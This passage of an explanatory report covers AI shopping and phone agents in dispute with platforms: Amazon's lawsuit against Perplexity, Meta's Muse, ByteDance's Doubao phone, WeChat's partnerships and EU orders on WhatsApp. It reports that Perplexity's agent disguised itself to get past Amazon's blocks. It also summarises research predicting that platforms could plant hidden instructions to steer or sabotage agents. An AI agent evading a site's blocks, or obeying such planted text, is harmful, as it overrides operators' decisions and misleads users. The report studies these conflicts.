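Amazon's complaint about advertising is more revealing. Companies pay Amazon to show their products to people. When an agent loads a page of kettles, the sponsored kettles load too, and Amazon has to identify those views and remove them before it bills the advertisers. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* quotes the complaint on the engineering this requires. Disguised agents are harder to filter out, and Amazon charges advertisers for any agent views it misses.

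Amazon put its damages at well over $260,000. Its advertising business took in $17.7 billion in the third quarter of 2025, or $260,000 roughly every two minutes. Advertising brought in $68 billion that year, about a tenth of Amazon's revenue, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). If agents took over a tenth of the activity that this advertising depends on, and advertisers refused to pay for it, Amazon would lose up to $6.8 billion a year. The loss would be lower because some of the revenue comes from ads outside the shop, such as those in Amazon's video service.

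Perplexity replied with a blog post, "Bullying is Not Innovation". It argued that Amazon should welcome easier shopping because it brings more sales, but that Amazon would rather show people advertisements and influence what they buy. The post accused Amazon of wanting to "eliminate user rights so that it can sell more ads right now", as PPC Land reported.

Amazon's use of its own agents gives this reply some weight. Its app includes Rufus, a shopping assistant, and "Buy For Me", an agent that buys goods from other companies' websites while the customer stays in Amazon's app. In January 2026 small retailers complained that Amazon had listed their products for this service without asking them, and Amazon told them they could opt out by email. Yet Amazon had said in a public statement about Comet that such services should respect a provider's decision on whether to take part, as food delivery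 apps do with restaurants. Amazon was treating a shop's silence as consent, but Perplexity went further by carrying on after Amazon had refused it several times.

### Who accesses the computer

Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025 in the federal court in San Francisco, under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. Under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity had intentionally accessed a computer without permission, or beyond the permission it had, and that this access had given it information and caused a loss of at least $5,000 within a year.

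Amazon had a favourable precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, decided in 2016 by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Power Ventures gathered people's social media accounts in one place with their consent. Facebook blocked the company and sent it a cease-and-desist letter, but Power Ventures carried on, and the court held it liable. Amazon had taken the same two steps before suing.

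On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney followed that precedent and granted a preliminary injunction, which applies while a case is in progress. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that she found "strong evidence" of unauthorised access, although WSGR Data Advisor says she thought the question was close. In her view, a customer's permission could not replace Amazon's. She barred Perplexity from using agents on Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the data they had collected. The order never took effect because the Ninth Circuit paused it during the appeal, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported on 17 March.

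Three judges heard the appeal in June and lifted the injunction on 4 August. In an opinion by Judge Milan Smith, they concluded that Perplexity had not entered Amazon's servers directly. The customer's browser requests pages from Amazon, and Perplexity's servers exchange screenshots and instructions only with the customer's computer. EFF, a digital rights group, had described the system this way in a joint brief with Mozilla and others, and the judges found the description consistent with what both companies had told them.

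Amazon also argued that Perplexity had entered by means of the Assistant, since Perplexity's servers directed each action, but the judges rejected this too. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which they read as a person or a company, not software. They regarded the Assistant as a tool, "however advanced", and held that the customer was using it. Power Ventures was different because its own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook without passing through a user's machine. The Californian claim failed for the same reason as the CFAA claim.

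The judges gave two further reasons for reading the law narrowly. The CFAA is a criminal law as well as a basis for lawsuits, so courts resolve its ambiguities in the defendant's favour. And if Perplexity was breaking into Amazon's computers, its customers might be committing a crime by helping it. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* reports that the judges also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak and its security concerns unconvincing. Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

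The judges explained whose computer makes the connection, but they gave little attention to the AI's role in making decisions. When a customer asks for a kettle, Perplexity's AI chooses each click, including which kettle to open first. The judges did not rule out this objection. Cooley notes that an agent with greater autonomy, or one whose maker controls it more closely, might still lead to a different result.

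On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, and the court refused on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported. The lawsuit itself continued in San Francisco.

### Contracts and the block on Muse

The appeals court ruled only on the meaning of "access" in the two hacking laws, based on the evidence available at an early stage of the case. It said it was not creating a new legal regime for AI agents, and it did not rule on tort claims. It added in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service with its users.

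Amazon could therefore still bring other claims. WSGR Data Advisor mentions trespass to chattels (interfering with someone's property, here Amazon's servers), tortious interference (for example, causing customers to break their contracts with Amazon), and violation of the federal ban on circumventing technical protections for copyrighted work. Amazon could also sue for breach of contract. Ropes & Gray points to LinkedIn, which failed to stop the data company hiQ under the CFAA but then won on its user agreement. hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction.

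LinkedIn had an easier contract case than Amazon does, because hiQ itself had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. When the Assistant makes a purchase, it is the customer who has agreed to Amazon's terms, so Amazon must either connect Perplexity to the customer's breach or find a promise that Perplexity made itself. The November 2024 undertaking could be such a promise, if a court regards it as binding.

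Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September 2026. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. The court's decision rested on the finding that those servers never contact Amazon's. If Amazon proved that they do, it could also revive the hacking claims.

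Amazon might instead pursue the customers. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomed the ruling, but the law professor Eric Goldman, who published the article on his blog, asked where it left Perplexity's users. If they are the ones accessing the site, they are also breaking its rules. Amazon is unlikely to sue people over ordinary purchases. It could close their accounts, but it would then lose their other purchases.

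The day before filing the new complaint, Amazon blocked another agent, Meta's Muse, a personal assistant that can make purchases. Meta had launched Muse a few days earlier and had refused Amazon's request to exclude Amazon's shop. From the evening of 20 September, people who sent Muse to Amazon saw a message that the agent was unauthorised and that its continued access broke the conditions they had agreed to. Amazon said that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had said at the launch that Muse could use passwords from secure storage without seeing them.

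Amazon and Meta already do business together. Since 2023, people who link their Amazon and Meta accounts have been able to buy Amazon products from ads on Facebook and Instagram without leaving those apps. Amazon accepts orders that begin in Meta's apps when it has agreed to the arrangement and knows where the customer came from.

Comet runs on the customer's machine, while Muse runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, according to TechSpot. Muse's requests therefore probably reach Amazon from Meta's computers, which would make them easier to recognise than traffic from a customer's home. Running in the cloud also takes Muse outside the arrangement that protected Perplexity, and a court could find that Meta itself accesses Amazon's servers.

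The ruling gives companies that build agents a reason to run them on the customer's own device, where the legal risk to the company is lower. WSGR Data Advisor advises them to avoid direct connections between their servers and the websites their tools use. But shops have the most trouble telling an agent from a customer when the agent runs on the customer's computer. An agent in her browser can also reach every other site she has logged in to, and she bears that security risk.

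### Marro and Torr on agents and closed platforms

Samuele Marro and Philip Torr, researchers at the University of Oxford, argue in *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* that companies like Amazon will find it very hard to keep agents out. Until recently, a dominant company could usually keep its platform closed just by not paying for an open interface. Marro and Torr think AI agents can get around the lack of one, because they can translate between two services' data formats without a programmer writing a converter and can operate an interface made for people when there is no API. Any two services could then exchange data without a shared format or the owners' help. They call this "universal interoperability" and expect it to be far cheaper than earlier methods and, in effect, unavoidable.

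They welcome the change because it would weaken monopolies and let people move their data. They also expect new security risks and technical debt, meaning makeshift connections that somebody later has to repair or replace. They advise AI researchers to support universal interoperability while building safeguards against these problems.

An agent is an adapter in the first section's sense, but it is more general than Honeywell's because an agent that can use one shop's website can use most others. Ten assistants would have needed 10,000 connectors to reach 1,000 services. Ten agents can replace those connectors, as long as the services' websites stay open to them.

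Amazon's case supports the argument about cost. Perplexity didn't need an API or permission, and it got past a block in a day. Amazon says many engineers had to spend significant time just finding Comet. Most of the work falls on the platform, which has to repeat the search after each update.

It is harder to argue that platforms can't prevent this access. Amazon detected Comet despite its disguise, and it stopped Muse within days of the launch, at least for the users who saw the message. Perplexity responded to its block by disguising Comet in a new way. Meta may be less willing to do the same because it has to consider advertisers, regulators and its commercial relationship with Amazon. A company that wants to be a reliable partner for shops and banks can't easily hide its agent from them, so blocking is more effective against large, established companies than Marro and Torr's argument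 suggests.

Judge Chesney's order would have kept Comet out of Amazon, but the order failed largely because of how Perplexity had arranged its servers. A contract claim could still succeed where the hacking claims failed. Even if Amazon had no technical way to block an agent, the agent would be hard to sell if its maker risked damages for every purchase.

The strongest support for Marro and Torr is that better defences against agents would also reduce Amazon's sales. Ropes & Gray suggests bot detection, limits on the rate of requests and stricter rules for browsers that identify themselves. Amazon could also ask for a code from the customer's phone at checkout, as banks did against screen scraping. But each check also slows down human customers, who buy less when shopping is tedious. Amazon can therefore make agents unreliable more easily than it can keep them out entirely.

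Unreliable access can still lead a platform to reconsider, as scraping did with American banks. A retailer in the same position would adopt a shopping standard that lets it recognise each agent and set terms, and two such standards appeared within four months.

### Two shopping standards

OpenAI and the payment company Stripe published the Agentic Commerce Protocol on 29 September 2025, along with Instant Checkout, a ChatGPT feature that used it. Customers in the United States could buy from Etsy sellers without leaving the conversation, and shops that use Shopify were to follow. ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users.

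Under the Agentic Commerce Protocol, a shop gives ChatGPT a list of its products. When a customer chooses a kettle, ChatGPT opens a checkout session with the shop's server and sends the item and her address. The server returns the price, tax and delivery choices. Once she approves the total, the payment company creates a token that only this shop can use, up to the agreed amount and for a limited time. The shop charges the token through its usual payment provider and confirms the order. The shop can refuse the sale, and it remains the legal seller, responsible for delivery and returns.

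This addresses most of Amazon's stated complaints about Comet. The shop knows which agent is calling and controls the price and delivery options the customer sees, and the agent never enters the customer's account. But this does not address advertising income. Shops also paid OpenAI a fee on each completed purchase, which press reports put at 4 per cent for Shopify's merchants. In the condition from the first section, the payment *P* to the platform becomes negative, because a shop that connects pays the company whose agent brings the customer.

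In March 2026 OpenAI withdrew Instant Checkout, saying it would let shops handle payment and concentrate on helping people find products. Very few of Shopify's merchants had gone live by then. Walmart had offered a large selection through the feature, and Daniel Danker, a Walmart executive, said customers who had to pay inside ChatGPT bought about a third as often as those who clicked through to Walmart's site. Walmart switched to putting its own assistant, Sparky, inside ChatGPT. The protocol survived, but OpenAI, which had the largest AI assistant, had failed to take over checkout even from shops that were willing to let it.

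Google had announced the Universal Commerce Protocol in January 2026 after developing it with Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair, Target and Walmart. A shop that adopts it publishes a file at a fixed address on its website that lists the functions it supports, such as checkout, linking a customer's account or reporting on an order. The agent presents a similar profile, and the two use the functions they have in common. If a purchase needs something the agent cannot handle, the shop sends a link, and the customer finishes on the shop's own page. Messages can travel over MCP, A2A or an ordinary API.

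Both protocols let an agent complete a purchase from a participating shop. Google's covers more of what happens before and after the payment. Large retailers helped write it from the start, and they had reason to protect their control over customers. Shopify and Etsy had already joined OpenAI's project, so they were supporting both protocols.

On 24 April 2026 Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and Stripe joined the council that oversees the Universal Commerce Protocol. Two days earlier, Amazon had told the Ninth Circuit that Comet was "a textbook violation" of the law, according to Law360's *Amazon.com Services LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*. Stripe had written the other protocol with OpenAI, but it earns fees whichever assistant shoppers use, so it gains more if agent shopping spreads than if one standard wins.

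### What Amazon has agreed to

Amazon's seat on the council gives it a say in how the protocol develops but does not require Amazon to adopt the protocol in its own shop. Shops that do adopt it still choose what to offer agents. Five months after joining, Amazon blocked Muse, whose maker also has a seat.

Joining the council is therefore consistent with suing Perplexity. In both cases, Amazon wants agents to identify themselves and shops to be able to refuse them. Amazon also has a buyer's interest in the standard, because "Buy For Me" orders from other companies' shops and would work better if they all accepted the same requests. If customers come to shop mainly through agents, Amazon will have helped write the rules. Amazon has not explained how much each of these reasons mattered.

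Other retailers were more welcoming to agents from the start. Chris Jones of the consultancy PSE Consulting said in 2025 that almost all the merchants he spoke to were keen to deal with them, PPC Land reported. Advertising probably explains much of the difference between Amazon's and Walmart's attitudes. Walmart's advertising brought in about $4.4 billion in the year to January 2025, less than 1 per cent of its revenue, while advertising makes up about a tenth of Amazon's revenue.

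A rough calculation with invented figures shows how much this could matter. Suppose a shop earns $6 on each order from the sale itself and $4 from advertising. An order through an agent brings in only the $6. If the shop refuses agents, a customer who would have used one either shops in person, which is worth $10, or goes elsewhere, which is worth nothing. For 100 such customers, admitting agents earns $600, while refusing them earns $1,000 if everyone stays and $600 if 40 leave. The shop should therefore refuse unless it expects more than 40 in 100 to leave. Write *m* for what the sale earns and *q* for the advertising. The threshold is then

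*q* / (*m* + *q*).

A shop that earns 50 cents an order from advertising and the same $6 from the sale should admit agents if it expects more than about 8 in 100 shoppers to leave when it blocks agents. The calculation leaves out the value of knowing the customer and any fee to the agent's maker, which would make a shop more reluctant to admit them. It also leaves out any new customers that agents bring, which would make a shop more willing.

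On this reasoning Amazon could safely refuse Comet, since few people would give up Amazon for Perplexity's browser. ChatGPT is a more serious test because so many people already ask it what to buy, but Amazon has kept it out too. PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute* reports that in August 2025 Amazon changed its robots.txt file, which tells automated visitors which pages to avoid, to exclude software from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The file is only a request and does not stop an agent that operates a customer's browser.

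Amazon's other dealings with OpenAI have been much closer. On 3 November 2025, the day before Amazon sued Perplexity, OpenAI agreed to buy $38 billion of computing from Amazon Web Services over seven years. In February 2026 Amazon said it would invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, most of it subject to conditions, and OpenAI agreed to develop customised models for the products that Amazon's customers use. OpenAI's technology can therefore help people shop through Amazon's own assistant, while Amazon keeps control of the page and the advertisements. But the investment did not open the shop to OpenAI's own agents, and in September 2026 TechSpot reported that Amazon was working to block them, along with Google's.

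Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October 2025 that the company was "having conversations" with possible partners among outside agents, but that the customer's experience had to be good. By late September 2026 Amazon had not permitted agents from Perplexity, Meta, Google or OpenAI to buy in its shop. Comet's users could still send the Assistant there. Doing so violated Amazon's terms, but under the appeals court's reading it did not mean that Perplexity was breaking the hacking laws.

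When Amazon spokesperson Lara Hendrickson explained the block on Muse that month, she used almost the same words Amazon had used about Comet ten months earlier. She said agents that buy from other businesses should operate openly and respect a business's decision whether to take part. Amazon replaced Comet's name with Muse's and kept the comparison with restaurants and airlines.

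## The Doubao phone and China's largest apps

While Perplexity's agent worked inside a web browser, ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, built its agent into a phone's operating system, where it could use almost any app the owner had installed. ZTE made the phone, the M153, under its Nubia brand, and it went on sale on 1 December 2025 for 3,499 yuan ($495). The assistant is named after ByteDance's Doubao chatbot. The M153 was a prototype for developers and people in the industry, but it sold out immediately.

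Android normally keeps apps apart, so a shopping app can't press buttons in a banking app. A permission called INJECT_EVENTS removes that barrier by letting software send taps and swipes to whatever is on the screen. Phone makers usually reserve it for their own system components, so ByteDance needed a phone maker as a partner. Most of those it approached refused such deep access, partly because they were building their own assistants, according to Caixin's *In Depth* (2025). ZTE had less to protect, since its share of the smartphone market had fallen to 1.5 per cent by 2019.

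Suppose the phone's owner asks for the cheapest kettle on Taobao, JD.com and Pinduoduo, three competing shopping apps. The assistant opens the first app and, much as Comet did, sends an image of the screen to its maker's servers, where an AI model chooses the next step. Unlike with Comet, the operating system carries out that step, and Taobao receives what looks like the touch of a finger. The assistant did not need Taobao's permission, though ByteDance said that it needs the owner's permission to operate the phone and leaves payments and identity checks to her.

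### Two days in WeChat

On 3 December some Doubao phone owners who had used the assistant in WeChat were logged out and shown a message about an abnormal login environment. WeChat, which belongs to Tencent, combines messaging with payments, bookings and shopping, and has 1.4 billion users. Lv, Li and Zheng reported in *WeChat, Some Chinese Banking Apps Block Access to ByteDance's New AI Agent* that the apps of two large state banks, Agricultural Bank of China and China Construction Bank, were telling customers to turn the assistant off. Taobao, the payment app Alipay and Tencent's game Honor of Kings soon restricted it too. Tencent said it had taken no specific action and that users might have triggered its existing security controls.

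ByteDance backed down within days, first stopping the assistant from operating WeChat and then limiting it in financial apps, competitive games and apps that reward users for activity. By setting these limits, ByteDance conceded that some of the objections were sound, since an agent that plays a game for its owner is cheating, and one that collects rewards all night is close to fraud.

By the reasoning in the previous section, a platform can safely refuse agents if few of its customers would leave. Hardly anyone in China would give up WeChat to keep a phone, so Tencent risked very little. M153 owners risked much more, because a logout took away their access to WeChat itself as well as the agent's help with it.

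Marro and Torr argued that platforms would find it very hard to shut out agents that can operate any interface. The M153's agent had about the deepest access a phone can give, but it worked in WeChat for only two days. One reason may be that an app can check which phone it is running on. In September 2026, owners of the M153's successor received warnings about their device and lost access to Honor of Kings, although ByteDance said the assistant had done nothing in the game. Nobody has confirmed the cause, but a check on the phone itself would explain it. Recognising one or two phone models would have been easier for Tencent than finding Comet among millions of ordinary Chrome browsers was for Amazon.

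### Fraud or traffic

The banks had a strong security argument. Sacks (2026) writes in *China's Agentic AI Controversy* that the banks could not distinguish the agent's actions from the customer's, which made fraud harder to detect. In a video that spread widely in China, a user found that her bank balance was visible on other devices where she had logged in to Doubao. An industry expert told a Chinese newspaper that ByteDance processed screen images on its servers without storing them or training on them. Still, the video showed that people could not easily tell where their data went.

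The problem went beyond ByteDance. A Chinese research institute tested six phones whose assistants used accessibility services, which Android provides for people with disabilities. The assistants could see bank card passwords and chat logs, and some phones left that access on after the assistant had ordered a taxi.

Liability is also unclear. If the assistant orders two kettles instead of one, Taobao can't distinguish this from a logged-in customer pressing the button twice. *微信、支付宝会给豆包手机“开门”吗？*, an analysis on the Chinese technology site 钛媒体, points out that nobody has settled who decides whether the user wanted such an action, or who is responsible for the mistake.

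According to the same analysis, the commercial conflict is more important. Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, told a forum that the phone had "taken a bite out of someone else's cake". Alibaba, which owns Taobao, earned 343.9 billion yuan (about $48 billion) in its 2025 financial year from what it calls customer management, which includes the fees merchants pay for visibility in its apps. Like Amazon, it stands to lose some of that income if agents do the shopping.

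Tencent had also cited privacy in earlier disputes. In 2017 it reported Huawei to regulators over a phone that recommended restaurants based on the owner's private WeChat conversations. In 2020 it blocked links in WeChat to the office apps of Alibaba and ByteDance. That block is harder to separate from competition, because Tencent also sells office software.

Fear of fraud and defence of traffic would both have led to a block in the first week, so the block is weak evidence of the motive. The two motives should lead to different behaviour afterwards. A company worried about fraud would first close payments, logins and private chats to agents, and would have less reason to keep them away from product listings. It would also admit any agent that used a safer channel and met the same conditions. A company defending its traffic would refuse harmless functions as well, and would choose its partners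 according to what they compete in. Extra permissions for the platform's own agent would be only weak evidence of a commercial motive, because a company can see what its own agent does and has to answer for it. The clearest evidence would come from how a platform treats two outside agents that use the same channel.

### WeChat opens to phone makers

In June 2026 Tencent confirmed that it was working with Huawei, Honor, Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo to let their phone assistants use WeChat. Chang (2026) described this in *WeChat to take commands from AI assistants in major shift for Tencent* as a change of direction for Tencent, which had denied outside assistants deep access to its app. Honor was the first of the five phone makers to connect its assistant, Yoyo. Once an owner has authorised the connection, she can ask Yoyo to message her sister, and Yoyo passes the request to WeChat, which sends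 the message and reports back.

Tencent calls this A2A, for agent-to-agent, a method that companies can use without the Agent2Agent protocol. *发微信不用再点开了？* (韦 and 张, 2026), a Beijing News report, quotes the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, who called the arrangement a compromise between phone makers and Internet companies. He warned that it would be hard to expand if companies kept making their own arrangements without a common standard.

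WeChat opened only a few functions. In the test reported in 爱范儿's *微信终于要给 AI 手机开门了* (2026), Yoyo could send text messages, start calls and open the scanner or payment code, but could not send pictures or transfer money. Blocking transfers fits the security explanation better than blocking pictures does, though Tencent may simply have been starting small. Tencent was also testing its own agent, Xiaowei, which can use WeChat's functions and the mini-programs inside it, small apps from other companies that sell things such as meals and flights.

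Tencent had good reason to deal with the phone makers. The six largest phone makers' assistants had 535 million users in September 2025, compared with 287 million for standalone AI apps, according to Caixin. The phone makers also run the app stores on their phones, and none is a major rival to WeChat in messaging. ByteDance competes with Tencent in video, games and office software. ZTE was not among the five companies Tencent named. If Tencent refused to give ByteDance the same link on the same terms as Honor, security would no longer explain the refusal.

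Alipay has made a similar arrangement with StepFun, an AI start-up that launched its own phone in 2026. StepFun's assistant works out what the user wants and hands the task to Alipay's own agent, which finds a merchant, creates the order and checks for fraud. The user confirms the payment. A newcomer's assistant can therefore work with Alipay, but only if Alipay agrees and keeps control of the transaction.

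### The 155 refusals

ByteDance's second phone, the NaviX Ultra, went on sale on 16 September 2026 with a new set of rules for how its assistant operates apps, the Screen Automation Execution Protocol (SAEP). Under SAEP, an app's developer can refuse all automation or only certain pages or actions, such as taking screenshots or entering text. For the first 30 days, the assistant would operate only apps whose developers had agreed. After that, ByteDance would treat developers who had not responded as having agreed, and would open their apps to the assistant in stages according to risk. Developers can still refuse at any time.

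When the 30 days ended on 14 October, ByteDance published the final list of refusals. It had 155 apps, including 66 from Tencent and its affiliates, 23 from Alibaba's group, 14 from the video company Kuaishou and 11 from the delivery company Meituan, according to 极客公园's *第一款AI手机，被半个互联网“拒”了* (2026). Several banks and the three big telephone companies also refused. Phone owners can still use all these apps by hand.

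The list gives no reasons, but security explains some refusals better than others. Banks and makers of competitive games have obvious grounds to refuse. Tencent also refused access to its video-meeting app and its chatbot, Yuanbao, as did DeepSeek and Kimi, two chatbots from independent AI companies. *151款应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手，微信、淘宝、王者荣耀、DeepSeek在列* (吕, 2026) attributes the chatbots' refusals to competition, since a rival's assistant could use their screens to complete its own tasks. SAEP would have let all these companies close only their sensitive pages, but refusing everything requires only one form, and a cautious legal department might do that with any rival's protocol.

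ByteDance gave its own apps an advantage too. 每日经济新闻's *“豆包手机二代”落地* (2026) reported that on the day the NaviX Ultra went on sale, the assistant could not post, shop or order food in WeChat, Xiaohongshu, Taobao or Meituan, but gave priority to ByteDance's own products. Some antitrust rules proposed in China would stop Doubao from steering shoppers to the store in Douyin, ByteDance's video app. Taobao's and Pinduoduo's refusals to let the assistant in make such steering more likely, because they leave it fewer other places to send shoppers.

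### Gatekeepers of attention

*Superplatforms Are Strategically Compelled to Counteract AI Agents* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) anticipated much of this conflict about six months before the M153 appeared. It defines a superplatform as the main gateway through which people reach other companies' information or services, such as Google in search or Amazon in shopping. The platform's owner decides what users see, learns from what they do, and sells advertisers access to them. An agent skips the advertisements and becomes a gateway itself. It chooses which shop to open and learns the user's preferences, so merchants may start paying the agent's maker, instead of the platform, for a good position.

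Lin and colleagues describe three possible responses. A platform can build its own agent, but they expect this to fall short because users want help across services, while Amazon's agent can only shop and Uber's can only order rides. It can restrict or charge for its API, but this doesn't stop an agent that operates the screen. The third response is to disrupt the agent. They think a platform can hardly tell such an agent from a person, so they expect platforms to use tricks that people won't notice, such as an altered background image or instructions buried in a user agreement. These would make the agent fail or steer it towards products the platform wants to sell. Lin and colleagues do not endorse such tactics.

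The Chinese companies built their own agents and restricted access, as Lin and colleagues predicted. But WeChat's agent is less confined than Uber's because other companies' mini-programs already run inside WeChat. An agent that can order dinner and book a flight within one app does much of what Lin and colleagues thought only an independent agent could do.

The prediction of hidden sabotage fits less well, because the banks displayed their warnings openly and WeChat's users knew at once that something had gone wrong. Companies that can recognise a phone, or put their names on a public list of refusals, have little need to trick its agent. The paper's title also overstates its conclusion. Lin and colleagues accept that agents and platforms can profit from working together, and call disruption "a possible outcome, not an inevitable one". The deal between Alipay and StepFun is the kind of cooperation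 they had in mind, in which an agent finds what the user wants and a platform handles the sale.

Lin and colleagues have since revised the paper, which now cites work from July 2026 and separates two layers of the problem. The functional layer consists of protocols such as MCP and A2A, which make a connection technically possible. The governance layer determines who gets access, who is responsible, how the parties share the money and what users can demand. WeChat and Honor already have a working connection, so their remaining disagreements with other companies are about governance.

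Lin and colleagues ask whether a platform's block addresses a demonstrable risk or impairs rival agents while sparing the platform's own. By that test, the banks' blocks are easier to justify than Tencent's 66 refusals. They also ask whether users can see how an agent chooses between services. Someone who asks Doubao for a weekend hotel in Shanghai should be able to find out whether it picked a booking site for its price or because the site paid ByteDance. A user's permission does not by itself entitle either the platform or the agent to speak for users.

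### Chinese rules on agents

On the day the M153 went on sale, a Chinese industry committee on cloud computing standards published security guidelines for agents. Under the guidelines, an agent must not imitate a user to get past another app's verification, and the committee's approach calls for permission from both the user and the app. American appeals judges later treated Perplexity's agent as the customer's tool, which made the platform's consent matter less under the hacking laws. The Chinese guidelines are not law, but Tencent's link with Honor follows the two-permission principle. ByteDance's SAEP follows it only partly, because it treats a developer's silence as permission.

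Other proposals deal with harm. Chen Tianhao, a professor at Tsinghua University, wants a standard, possibly binding, that would make an agent stop and return control to the user before a risky step such as a transfer. Other proposals would require phones to process chats and photos without sending them to a server. In March 2026 Sacks reported that regulators were watching how people used the phone before deciding whether to intervene. In October companies still set the working rules on access, through SAEP, private agreements and terms of service such as Tencent's ban on unauthorised software in its games.

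The "AI agents" that Alibaba and ByteDance disabled in July 2026 were chatbot characters, not phone assistants. Users of Qwen and Doubao could create characters, such as a tutor or a companion, with a fixed personality and manner of speaking. *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026) linked their removal to government rules on humanlike AI that took effect on 15 July. The rules, which cite risks such as addiction and leaks of private information, cover services that offer sustained emotional interaction. Workplace assistants and customer service bots that don't offer it are exempt. Trivium China's *ByteDance joins Ali in pulling AI agents offline* (2026) reported that both companies were removing the features to comply, although ByteDance's notice to users mentioned only "product function adjustments". Two months later ByteDance released the consumer version of its phone assistant.

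## Meta's ban on rival AI assistants in WhatsApp

Chinese regulators left companies to decide which assistants could work inside WeChat. But when Meta shut rival assistants out of WhatsApp, which has more than three billion users, competition authorities in Italy, Brazil, Türkiye and the EU each ordered it to keep the app open to those rivals. The orders came between December 2025 and June 2026.

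The rivals had used the WhatsApp Business API, the interface through which companies connect their own systems to WhatsApp, for example to send boarding passes or answer customers' questions. A person saved an assistant's phone number as a contact and typed a question, WhatsApp passed it to the servers of the assistant's maker, and an AI model wrote the reply. *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026) lists ChatGPT, Perplexity, Luzia and Poke among the assistants available. OpenAI said that more than 50 million people had used ChatGPT on WhatsApp. To offer a new assistant, a company needed only to have a phone number and accept Meta's standard terms, which did not restrict general-purpose assistants. WhatsApp users had nothing to install.

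The API gives an assistant much less access than a phone agent has. The assistant receives only what the user sends it and can't read her other chats or write to her sister for her, as Honor's assistant can in WeChat. It can reply freely only within 24 hours of her last message. The user doesn't share a password, and the assistant answers under its own name, so the security and liability problems that worried the banks hardly arise.

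Meta had a commercial reason to dislike the arrangement. According to Meta (2026), from 1 November 2024 to 30 September 2026 it charged ordinary businesses nothing for replies written by their staff or by another company's AI. AI companies had the same free terms before the dispute. Meta earned money from messages that businesses sent first, such as promotions. A shop sends both promotions and replies, but a chatbot mostly replies, so Meta earned almost nothing from chatbot traffic. Chatbots also competed with Meta AI, the assistant built into WhatsApp. In the first section's condition, *P* was close to zero and *C* was probably negative.

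### From a ban to a fee

On 15 October 2025 Meta changed its terms to exclude companies whose main product on WhatsApp was a general-purpose assistant. The change applied to new providers immediately and to existing ones from 15 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants* (2026). The terms still allowed AI for customer support, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Meta faces probe over WhatsApp AI policy*, so a travel agency could still use a chatbot to answer its customers. From 15 January Meta AI was the only general-purpose assistant left on WhatsApp.

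Italy's competition authority acted first. It was already investigating how Meta had added Meta AI to WhatsApp, and in December 2025 it ordered Meta to suspend the new terms in Italy. Meta called the order "fundamentally flawed" and said it would appeal. On 16 February, Meta began charging AI companies €0.0572 for each reply to an Italian user, as Neowin's *Meta to begin charging for third party AI chatbots on WhatsApp* reported.

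On 4 December the European Commission opened its own investigation covering the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) except Italy, which it left to the Italian authority. On 9 February 2026 the Commission sent Meta its preliminary charges and said that it intended to intervene before the investigation ended. Meta replied on 2 March, and two days later it replaced the ban with a fee. The fee ranged from €0.0490 to €0.1323 a message, depending on the country, and Meta offered this access for 12 months, according to eWeek's *Meta Opens WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots in Europe*.

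In April the Commission answered that the fee had the same effect as the ban, and it added Italy to its case. Meta defended itself at a hearing on 5 May and stopped charging in the area on 13 May. Morningstar's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots* describes this as an offer of one free month. On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore within five working days the terms that applied before 15 October 2025, which included free access.

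### The Commission's reasoning

The Commission can issue such an order, called an interim measure, before proving its case. It must first find that a company has broken competition law "at first sight" and that waiting would risk serious and irreparable harm to competition. In *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), the Commission applied this test and found that Meta had apparently dominated consumer messaging apps in the area since at least January 2023. It also found that Meta had apparently abused that position by closing an infrastructure "developed for and previously open to third parties", and then by charging a fee that amounted to a ban.

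The description of the API as built for other companies affects which legal test applies. European courts normally make a dominant company share an asset only if competitors cannot do business without it. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about Google's Android Auto system for cars, that this test does not apply to a platform that its owner developed for other companies to use. If WhatsApp's API is such a platform, the Commission need not show that an assistant would fail without it.

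The finding of urgency is more debatable. Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, warned that the market might have tipped towards one company by the end of the investigation, as other digital markets had. AOL's market could tip because people wanted to be on the same network as their friends, whereas an assistant doesn't become more useful when a friend uses the same one. But after a year of use, habits and stored memories make an assistant harder to leave, so one that gains millions of users through WhatsApp while its rivals are locked out could keep many of them.

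If Meta ignored the order, the Commission could fine it up to 10 per cent of its annual revenue, or about $20 billion on its 2025 figures. The Commission could also impose penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily revenue, or about $28 million, for each day of delay.

### How a fee can exclude a chatbot

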